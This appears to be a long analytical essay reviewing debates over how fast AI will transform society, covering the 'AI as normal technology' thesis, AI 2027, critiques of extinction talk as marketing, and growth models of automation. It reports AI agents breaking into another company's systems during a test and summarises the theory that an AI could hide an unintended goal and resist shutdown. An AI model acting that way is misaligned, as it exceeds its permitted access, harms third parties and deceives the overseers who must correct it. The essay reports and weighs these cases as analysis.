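The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own small motor. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains that owners could then remove the heavy shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order the work required. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the whole change to between 1880 and 1930. He considers the higher output from the same capital and labour more important than the energy that electric drive saved.

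A firm that gives every employee a chatbot but keeps all its procedures is roughly at the group-drive stage. If the comparison holds, disappointing returns at such a firm are poor evidence about what AI will eventually do. The gains from steam were also delayed. An IMF article (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that they came to Britain only after 1830, partly because steam-powered industries were at first a small share of the economy.

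These cases show that a powerful technology can take decades to pay off, but they don't show that it must. A factory owner who wanted unit drive often needed a new building, while a software company can change its product overnight. AI can also help its users reorganize their work around it, which an electric motor couldn't do.

### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is an incoherent concept. They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment, and think AI's effects depend on power. A system can be extremely capable and still have little power if people restrict what it may do.

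People often conflate intelligence with power. In *the mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains. Someone then asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Anyone who uses this definition assumes that a superintelligence would be powerful without showing how it would gain that power.

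Narayanan and Kapoor also object to treating human ability as a fixed level that machines will pass. In their view, people owe their abilities mainly to their tools, which now include AI, so advances in AI can improve human abilities as well as those of machines. They accept that computers far outperform people at chess, where huge amounts of computation give a decisive advantage, but they expect few important tasks to be like that. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, either at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

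Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario "AI 2027", replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that their claim was about trained teams with good data, not biology. They think such teams can already predict elections almost as accurately as possible, which forecasting contests can test. Their broader point about tools is harder to test. If a person's results depend almost entirely on an AI system, we learn little about human ability by counting those results as human.

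They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI. People would decide what the systems should do, audit the results and maintain safeguards such as fail-safes and circuit breakers, which stop a process when something goes wrong. They think people can do this without first solving alignment, the problem of training systems to behave as their makers intend. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Alexander wrote as a reply on behalf of the AI 2027 team, disputes this claim as well as those about superintelligence and slow diffusion. Human checks also slow down fast systems, so a company whose rivals have dropped them will be tempted to do the same. The forecast therefore depends partly on laws or customers requiring the checks.

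### Is diffusion really slow?

The most familiar evidence against slow diffusion is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that American adults took up generative AI faster than the personal computer at a comparable stage. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a company can deploy a product to millions of people at once, but diffusion depends on how much those people use it and for what. They also point out that ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million.

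Their best example is the "thinking" mode in ChatGPT, which used reasoning models. Nearly a year after OpenAI released it, fewer than 1% of users chose it on any given day. But when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and chose between modes automatically, use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. This weakens the example, because it shows that use had been low at least partly because people had to pick the mode themselves, not because habits change slowly. OpenAI fixed that with one update. Malpractice law will be harder to change, but some of the other obstacles to AI may be just as easy to remove.

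A deeper objection is that AI could do the adapting itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that very capable systems would learn on the job, fit themselves to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems. New employees do much the same, and firms don't reorganise for each one. The objection is strong where the costs of training staff and connecting software slow adoption, but weaker where the delay comes from someone else's decision. For example, an AI system could write an application to a regulator in an hour, but the regulator would still decide when to approve it.

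Narayanan and Kapoor also apply their speed limits to progress in AI itself. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their essay, takes them to mean that developers need experience from wide real-world use of each advance before they can make the next. It also gives the counter-argument that a system that becomes superhuman at coding may acquire general skills, such as planning, that let it improve in other fields with little feedback. AI's work in mathematics in 2026 is only weak evidence for this, because a program can check a proof without any experience of the world. Better evidence would be a model that had trained mostly on code and mathematics and quickly became good at running a shop or managing patients.

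AI can spread slowly across the whole economy and still change a few parts of it very quickly. An AI company owns its models, employs people who understand them and can use a new one internally long before the public does, so it can pass through all four stages in weeks. Criminals who attack computer systems face none of the liability or professional rules that restrain doctors, and an attack that usually fails can still be profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing institutions to absorb and respond to harms that nobody can predict. But many defenders are the slow institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, so slow diffusion could leave attackers with an advantage for years.

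Other critics accept most of the forecast but object to the word "normal". Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan, said that a change on the scale of electricity still seemed fairly abnormal to him. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan expects a gradual path over several decades to something very like AGI, which could replace people in much of what they do. If that interpretation is right, "normal" describes the speed of the change and not its eventual size.

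### What would count against it

Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many users, but Narayanan and Kapoor told their new supporters that they had probably misunderstood it. Their forecast did not depend on AI progress stalling, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against it. They considered GPT-5 a success in one sense, because OpenAI had worked to make its models easier to use.

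This is consistent, but it's unclear what evidence could change their minds. In the guide they describe the core of their thesis as almost tautological: AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and a long chain of causes connects a better model to a changed society. Few people would deny that, but it doesn't follow that the chain takes decades. The later stages would also have to stay slow as the models improve, and this is the claim that evidence about actual use can test.

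Narayanan and Kapoor used to dismiss the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but they now say they were wrong. In the 1990s, people who wanted the internet waited for prices to fall and first got some practice at work or at a friend's house. People can use a new AI capability the day it appears, and they have to keep deciding whether to bother. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, though it feels much faster.

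They also say that recursive self-improvement, the loop that Good described, would make them more likely to be wrong. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to it, and argued that it would not lead to superintelligence anyway, because a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. They admitted in a footnote that it might overturn their whole thesis.

By July 2026 the same qualification had become part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. He said people should take the possibility seriously, though he was not very worried about it. He still holds that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, which extends the argument of their 2025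 essay "AGI is not a milestone". This is mostly a change of emphasis, but it makes the forecast more conditional than many of its supporters assume.

### Common ground with AI 2027

"AI 2027", published two weeks before the essay, describes AI systems automating AI research and quickly becoming superintelligent. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points on which they agreed with three of the scenario's authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen.

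The two sides' most important agreement is about "strong AGI", which they define as systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both broadly expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. If someone develops and deploys it within the next decade, both agree that the result will not be normal, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful. This is the clearest test they offer. They don't expect strong AGI that soon, because they think it would have to develop through long interaction with the real world. In late 2025, the three AI 2027 authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

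Both sides thought AI systems might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still fail at booking a flight in 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. All five called alignment unsolved and opposed giving current systems autonomous control of critical infrastructure. They supported independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and warned that a secret, rapid increase in AI capabilities could be catastrophic. The two sides differed on whether methods of control other than alignment would keep working as AI became superhuman, and the AI 2027 side expected them to fail.

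One of their shared forecasts, that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks doubtful. If mathematics counts as science, and OpenAI's account of thousands of agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem is accurate, that forecast failed in less than a year. In that case both camps underestimated the technology, but only AI 2027 expects faster technical progress to bring the transformation of society much closer.

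## The view that talk of AGI and extinction serves the companies that sell AI

Narayanan and Kapoor treated "AI 2027" as a forecast and argued with its authors about whether it would come true. Other critics ask who profits when people believe such forecasts. In their view, an AI company benefits whenever someone calls its products world-changing, even if that person also warns that the products might kill everyone.

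The argument returned to the news in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He posted that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. The science writer Philip Ball complained in Prospect that journalists had hardly asked where such claims came from. Richard Seymour answered in the title of his Jacobin article, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026).

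Critics who argue this way may mean that companies gain from talk of AGI and extinction, that the people who talk like this don't believe what they say, or that what they say is false. They often move between these claims without noticing. Money flowing into a company helps show whether it gains, and a resignation helps show whether someone believes what they say, but neither is much evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

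### What the companies could gain

In late 2023, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. Their answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work on AI ethics at Google, begin their 2025 book *The AI Con* with this scene. They call p(doom) a ruse. They argue that the numbers aren't based on data, but make the companies look almost godlike and let powerful people imagine themselves saving humanity, while nobody looks at what automated systems are already doing.

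Critics cite the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in January 2020. A facial recognition search of 49 million photos had wrongly matched his driving licence to a video of a theft. Three years later, another false match led police to detain Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours when she was eight months pregnant, although the car thief in the footage was not visibly pregnant. These cases show the kind of harm people might overlook while they worry about superintelligence, but not that the worry made anyone overlook it. Williams's arrest came almost three years before ChatGPT.

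In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic describes how hype leads to harm more directly. People who overrate AI use it in war and health care before it is ready, and people unfamiliar with the technology are more likely to accept its mistakes.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who also used to work at Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI back to twentieth-century eugenics through what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, Jaiswal (2025) writes that they see the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse as two sides of the same coin. A company that presents AGI as a danger can call itself a safety organisation while it sells unsafe products and avoids responsibility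 for them.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label explains anything. Even if the intellectual history behind it is right, an idea with disreputable origins can be true. That history is also hard to reconcile with the charge that talk of AGI and extinction is salesmanship, because people driven by an ideology presumably believe it. Gebru and Torres have a better argument, which doesn't depend on the history, that engineers can't design adequate safety tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has specified what it is for.

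Talk of AGI and extinction may also help AI companies influence regulation. ITWeb warns of regulatory capture, in which the companies that officials should be scrutinising end up shaping the rules. A company can do this without drafting a law, by influencing which risks get attention and whose expertise counts. The article compares AI companies to tobacco firms and to a fossil fuel producer whose public statements contradicted its own climate projections. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows what strong evidence would look like, such as an internal memo in which executives dismissed the danger they were publicising. ITWeb cites nothing like that from an AI company.

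AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that treating superintelligence as destiny gives it priority over democratic governance, the environment and corporate accountability. It reports that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to alignment-focused safety research. That is a lot of money for a research field, but about 1% of the $30 billion or more that OpenAI was trying to raise in September 2026, according to Bloomberg.

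OpenAI's fundraising and its reported plans for a stock-market listing give it an obvious reason to sound powerful. But talk of extinction may help sales less than talk of AGI does. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, a harsh critic of the industry, as saying that AI companies promise investors an AI that can do your job, with your employer and the AI company splitting your former salary. AGI fits that promise well. The risk of extinction adds little to it beyond suggesting that the product is powerful, and it can frighten customers. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* says that Anthropic's executives, worried about how well their Mythos model could defeat cybersecurity, seem to have scared both themselves and the companies that license their products.

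### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave critics a name for this kind of warning in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021). He defined "criti-hype" as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic accepts the seller's account of what a product can do but calls it terrible instead of wonderful.

In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw retells Doctorow's example of Meta's advertising business. Mark Zuckerberg wants investors to think that Meta is amazingly good at making people buy things. Anyone who warns that Meta has built a mind-control ray repeats his pitch for free. On this view, a warning that AI will soon be too clever to control likewise advertises how clever it is.

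The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the AI companies' version "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a glossy report which warns that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and adds that Ford can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. The analogy makes the companies' behaviour look absurd and is a fair moral complaint. But it also shows why the advertising theory is specific to AI. No carmaker would try this, because a risk of fire doesn't make a truck better. An AI system that could outwit its makers would also be very good at other work, so its danger can help sell it.

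A warning is criti-hype only if it repeats a seller's exaggerated claim. If Meta really could control minds, a critic who warned of it would be right. So calling a warning criti-hype doesn't show that it is wrong. A skeptic has to show separately that the product can't do what the seller claims.

Vinsel later extended the complaint to academics. In a 2024 essay, which NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises, he objected that researchers who denounce the harms of technology often study fashionable inventions that few people use yet. This is good advice for someone who wants to reduce suffering now, but it is less help in judging a forecast, because a future danger has not yet harmed anyone researchers could study.

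### Marcus's "own goal"

Gary Marcus makes a separate criticism of people who warn about AI but have nothing to sell. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that those who said AGI was imminent wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead. In his view, they gave AI companies free publicity that made the companies rich, and they persuaded the White House that LLMs were critical to the nation's survival. Marcus does not oppose warning about AI in itself, and he thinks society should work much harder on AI safety.

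Marcus's main example is a dispute between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, who runs the US military. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to let the government use his company's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no person in the loop. Hegseth turned to OpenAI's Sam Altman, who signed a contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because of the hype. Marcus fears that governments will now use unreliable systems in war, and that nobody will listen if true AGI arrives.

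It's hard to know how much the warnings mattered. ChatGPT attracted users because it was useful, and investors and generals could have noticed that without the warnings. The founding of OpenAI is better evidence for Marcus's view than the contract is. Seymour recounts that fear of dangerous AI was part of the justification for starting the company in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Amodei, who shared the fear, later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and in both cases worry about the race led to another company joining it.

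Marcus could be right about this even if the forecasts were accurate, since an accurate forecast of AGI would attract even more money. He also thinks they were wildly inaccurate, but some of his evidence is now out of date. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that he saw no sign of LLMs outcompeting human scientists and technologists at anything except menial work such as autocompleting code. A year later, LLMs were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

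### Whether the speakers believe it

Most of these critics don't accuse anyone of lying. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Ball thinks the industry has told its myth so successfully that it now seems to believe the myth itself. Bender and Hanna accept that sellers sometimes "seem to believe their own marketing", but say that what matters is whether it sells the product.

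Coxon gave up his job, which is fairly strong evidence that he meant what he wrote. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* points out that nearly everyone else who makes such predictions goes on building AI, and concludes that they want the public to accept it as inevitable. Seymour describes their usual defence, that less careful people will build it if they stop: "The risk is the justification." Staying in the job is poor evidence of whether a researcher is sincere, because one who believed this defence would stay, and so would one who only wanted the salary.

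In a passage quoted in Eye, Bender and Hanna say that if AI developers cared about humanity's future, they would be working as hard as they could to build support for decarbonisation, instead of building ever larger models that use more energy. But someone who expects AI to threaten everyone within a decade could reasonably put that threat ahead of climate change. The rush to build larger models is harder to reconcile with that fear, unless one accepts the argument that less careful rivals would otherwise build them.

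On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, find this suspicious but warn that the executives may be trying to fool people about a danger that is nevertheless real. Until a slowdown actually begins, a company gives up nothing by agreeing to one, and a leading company might welcome a slowdown that kept its competitors behind it.

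Some of OpenAI's decisions did set back its own models. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

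It would be odd to delay a product that customers were waiting for just to make it sound more impressive. But OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, which would have given OpenAI legal and commercial reasons to pause whatever its leaders thought about superintelligence. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI believes it has trouble controlling its current agents, and much weaker evidence that it expects anything like extinction.

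Commercial motives also don't explain why people outside the companies give similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. In September he told the BBC that Hubinger's 10% seemed not unreasonable, but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Ball objects that knowing how to build an AI system doesn't make Hinton an authority on minds or societies, and notes that very few cognitive scientists share his suspicion that today's AI is conscious. This is a good reason not to defer to Hinton, but it isn't evidence that his warnings are commercially motivated.

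### Whether it is false

Claims about AGI and extinction may be true even if they benefit the companies that sell AI. A reader commenting on an essay by deBoer called the mistake of dismissing them for that reason Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why someone holds a belief instead of showing that it is wrong.

A speaker's motive affects how much weight their claims deserve. If a company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, its warning carries no information and should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate of the danger. A critic who wants to lower that estimate needs evidence about AI itself.

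Seymour argues that an LLM has no more goals than a thermostat. He is responding to the usual theory of AI risk, which he traces to Nick Bostrom. It holds that an AI system might acquire an unintended goal in training, hide it, and then seek resources and resist being switched off to achieve it. Seymour replies that an LLM is a fixed function that runs when someone uses it, and that its "goals" are only a researcher's description of regularities in its output. In his view, the theory's proponents treat this description as a cause that can generate further goals, without acknowledging that they are doing so.

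He may be right that LLMs want nothing, but a chess program wants nothing either and still finds the moves that a player determined to win would find. Safety depends on whether a system keeps choosing steps that lead to some outcome, including steps its makers didn't foresee. Researchers can test that without deciding whether the system has an inner life.

Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises Seymour's view that the models that attacked Hugging Face didn't rebel. OpenAI had connected them to tools and relaxed their restrictions for a test, so they did what people had set them up to do. ITWeb similarly says that "gone rogue" turns a failure of design or oversight into a story about an autonomous machine. Both are right that OpenAI is responsible. But by OpenAI's own account, it realised that its agents were probably behind the attack only about a week after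 it ended, so the attack can't have been what anyone there intended. The incident shows that capable agents can do serious damage without having a mind of their own, though such damage is still far from human extinction.

Seymour also treats OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof as hype, partly because the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the problem as unsolved. Clay has a waiting period, so it would still list the problem that way in 2026 even if the proof were perfect. Anyone can also check the result without trusting OpenAI, because the Lean code is public. Suspicion of motives makes more sense for numbers that outsiders can't check, such as Anthropic's estimate, made with the help of its own models, that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research.

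Someone can distrust the industry as much as Seymour does and still take the warnings seriously. Eight days before Jacobin published his article, it published Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats the existential risks as real and concludes that managing them will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that few on the left have joined Lovely in this, and that the left has largely ceded the debate to the right.

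## The view that transformation waits for AGI or superintelligence

A person can believe that AI is improving fast, and that the people who warn about it are sincere, and still expect society to stay much as it is until machines can do everything people do. The best argument for this threshold claim comes from the economics of growth:

1. An economy depends on many different tasks, and having more of one does not fully make up for lacking another.
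2. While people must do some of the necessary tasks, those tasks limit how much the economy can produce.
3. Only an AI system that can do all the tasks removes the limit.
4. A change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution cannot happen while the limit remains.
5. So such a change has to wait for AGI.

Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back the rest. Charles Jones of Stanford has done much of the recent work on them, and his main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his account of the 1986 launch, when record cold made the shuttle's rubber O-rings brittle. They leaked and the shuttle exploded, however well its other parts worked. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives the milder example of computers. People have 100 million times as many transistors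 on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### How much the remaining tasks hold back

The strength of the argument depends on how well an economy copes with a shortage of one task, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. The share of their money they spend on the cheaper task rises if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1. At σ = 0, they need the tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels and one frame.

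Data on computers suggest that σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that firms use vastly more computing power than they did in 2000, but the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%.

A simple model shows what follows. Take an economy with a very large number of equally important tasks, no inputs except labour, and one unit of labour for each task. If y is the output of a single task, total output is

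Y = (average of y^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks)^(σ/(σ−1))

With y equal to 1 everywhere, Y is also 1. Now suppose AI does a share s of the tasks for free and in unlimited amounts. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so an unlimited y raised to that power is zero and the free tasks add nothing to the average. The workers who used to do them spread out over the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1−s) units of labour. Output becomes

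Y = ((1−s) × (1/(1−s))^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks AI does for free | Output, σ near 0 | Output, σ = 0.3 | Output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

The formula confirms that the tasks people do limit output, which stays finite as long as s is below 1. But it allows a huge change before s reaches 1. If people still did a tenth of the tasks, the economy would produce 100 times as much as before with σ at 0.5, and ten times as much even with σ near 0. By comparison, US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, which multiplies it by about 20 in 150 years. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 116 years.

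The example favors AI by assuming that displaced workers can do any remaining task as well as the people already doing it. A translator may not be able to become an electrician. If nobody changes tasks, output rises only to (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)) times its original level. For σ = 0.5, output doubles when half the tasks are free and rises tenfold when nine tenths are free. With σ near 0, there is almost no gain.

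Jones and Tonetti use this less generous version for two calculations. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% at their preferred value of 0.3. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and they assume half of that pays for cognitive tasks. If AI did all of those tasks for free, GDP would rise by about 18%, or by about 48% if the displaced workers all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well. These gains are modest mainly because cognitive tasks make up only a third of the economy, far less than nine tenths. The calculations also hold today's list of tasks fixed, so they leave out any new products that free cognitive work would make possible.

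The gain in output depends heavily on σ, which nobody knows precisely. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates from 0.3 to 0.7, but these measure substitution between capital and labour, which in their model sets an upper bound on substitution between tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that other models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67. With nine tenths of the tasks free and workers able to move, output rises 27-fold at σ = 0.3 and about 1,000-fold at 0.67.

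### From a limit to runaway growth

The threshold claim is stronger if "transformation" means a lasting acceleration of growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) connects automation with Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors that improve quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while those that improve slowly, including many services, take up more of it. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". But if AI takes over every task in production and research, growth can explode in the paper's model.

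It can explode because an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise and train people. If machines do everything, then, before any improvement in the machines themselves,

growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and starts with capital worth 2.5 years' output. Each unit of capital therefore yields 0.4 units of output a year, and the economy grows at an ordinary rate of 3% (0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05) with no extra workers. But if the machines also became 10% more productive each year, as Jones and Tonetti assume when they model the whole economy on the computer industry, growth would start at 13%, reach 30% in a little over a decade and keep rising.

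A common threshold for explosive growth is 30% a year, about ten times the recent world rate. An economy growing that fast doubles in under three years. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, and Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) discuss such growth as a possibility once AI can substitute for human labour. The arithmetic above shows that substitution alone may not be enough. The machines must also get better or cheaper, or the economy must invest much more of its output.

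Jones and Tonetti simulate how economic growth might change as AI automates more work. If AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950, growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines across the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income in the simulation then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

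These numbers are preliminary. In January, Jones and Tonetti had estimated the slow scenario's gain by 2060 at 19%. In his May slides, Jones lowered that to about 15% and put the fast scenario's growth in 2040 at 13%. The March version of the fast scenario also starts too high, with growth of 4.2% a year in 2020, about twice the long-run American rate.

In the slow scenario, economic growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines can eventually do everything or 3% of tasks will always need people. After that, growth explodes in the first case and in the second falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

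Their work on the past also counts against the premise that a huge change must wait until machines do every task. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in productivity since then would not have happened. So automation made the country far richer while people were still doing many essential tasks.

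The 87% figure is fragile, however, because Jones and Tonetti estimated automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. In their baseline, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Critics of the model mostly think it makes the threshold look too distant. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that its basic parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. New ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would direct their research at whichever task was holding them back. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers, and it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. Coey admits that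 suggesting such additions is much easier than building a model with them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they gather data and eventually take over every task, even when σ is below 1.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. This depends on robots being able to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Energy and other physical inputs would then be scarce instead of human labour, so a low elasticity of substitution (σ) would no longer limit growth to the slow pace at which people improve. Part of the evidence is that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks, but those measurements mainly concern software, so the claim that physical work will follow the same trend needs separate evidence.

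Jones doesn't hold the strict threshold claim. He thinks growth will speed up once AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links, and he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also thinks serious harm could come well before the largest gains, because damage to one link can break a whole chain. For example, a criminal might hack the financial system using AI that was superhuman only at software. GDP can also miss important benefits. Conversable Economist suggests that if AI-assisted medical research gave people several more decades of healthy life, that might matter more to them than its effect on growth.

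### Patel on learning at work

Jones sees a similar threshold within individual jobs. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because radiologists do more than read scans. If AI takes over 75% of the tasks in a job, the person doing the rest may become more valuable, but if it takes over all of them, wages fall.

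Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view by trying to get useful work out of LLMs. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending perhaps a hundred hours on tools to rewrite transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, which are short, self-contained and made up entirely of language. Their main fault was that they never got better, whereas a human editor improves by noticing small mistakes and learning what the audience likes. An LLM can pick up Patel's preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends.

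AI researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Patel compares writing instructions for an LLM to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom gets one attempt before the teacher sends them away and writes notes for the next. No student will learn to play from the notes, however good they become.

Patel expected that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped completely. He disagreed with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who thought companies could automate white-collar work within five years even without further progress, by collecting data on each kind of job. Patel's figure is a guess and an upper limit. Losing even 15% of office jobs would be a major event, though most office jobs would remain.

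Patel's argument allows for a sudden jump in output, whereas in the task formula output rises smoothly as AI takes over more tasks. Most jobs require some learning at work, so while AI lacks that ability, people could remain in thousands of tasks for years. Once AI gains it, many of those tasks could be automated at about the same time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes a smaller jump of this kind. Automating one step of a process brings larger gains when AI can also do the steps next to it, so some of the gains arrive only when AI is good enough to handle a longer chain.

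Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning*, replied that LLMs would be transformational even if they stayed at roughly their mid-2025 level and never learned on the job. People would find better ways to use them and redesign work around what they can do. Factories eventually benefited from electric motors in the same way, so his objection is plausible over decades but weaker over a few years.

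The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with Patel that mass automation of office work needed further progress, but he doubted that learning was usually the obstacle. In programming, he said, AI systems still failed to match people who had three hours for a task, mostly because the systems got confused or were poor at working alone. Later progress supports him on programming. Williams reports that the length of certain software tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024. But writing a self-contained program requires little knowledge of a particular employer, unlike the work of Patel's editor, who has to know what one audience likes.

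Patel returned to the subject in December 2025, when AI companies were paying for training environments in which models could practise using web browsers or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. The first claim is too strong, because a company might sensibly pay for practice to sell a better product this year even if it expected to have models that learn better in three years.

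In the same Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he predicted that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that matching people might take another five to ten years. He expected gradual improvement, as with in-context learning (an LLM's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt) since GPT-3, so he didn't expect the first company to make progress on continual learning to gain a large lead over its rivals. In June he had predicted "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once someone solved the problem, although even then he expected early versions to be flawed. If continual learning does arrive in stages, its effects will probably be gradual too, and it will be hard to say when AI crossed the threshold.

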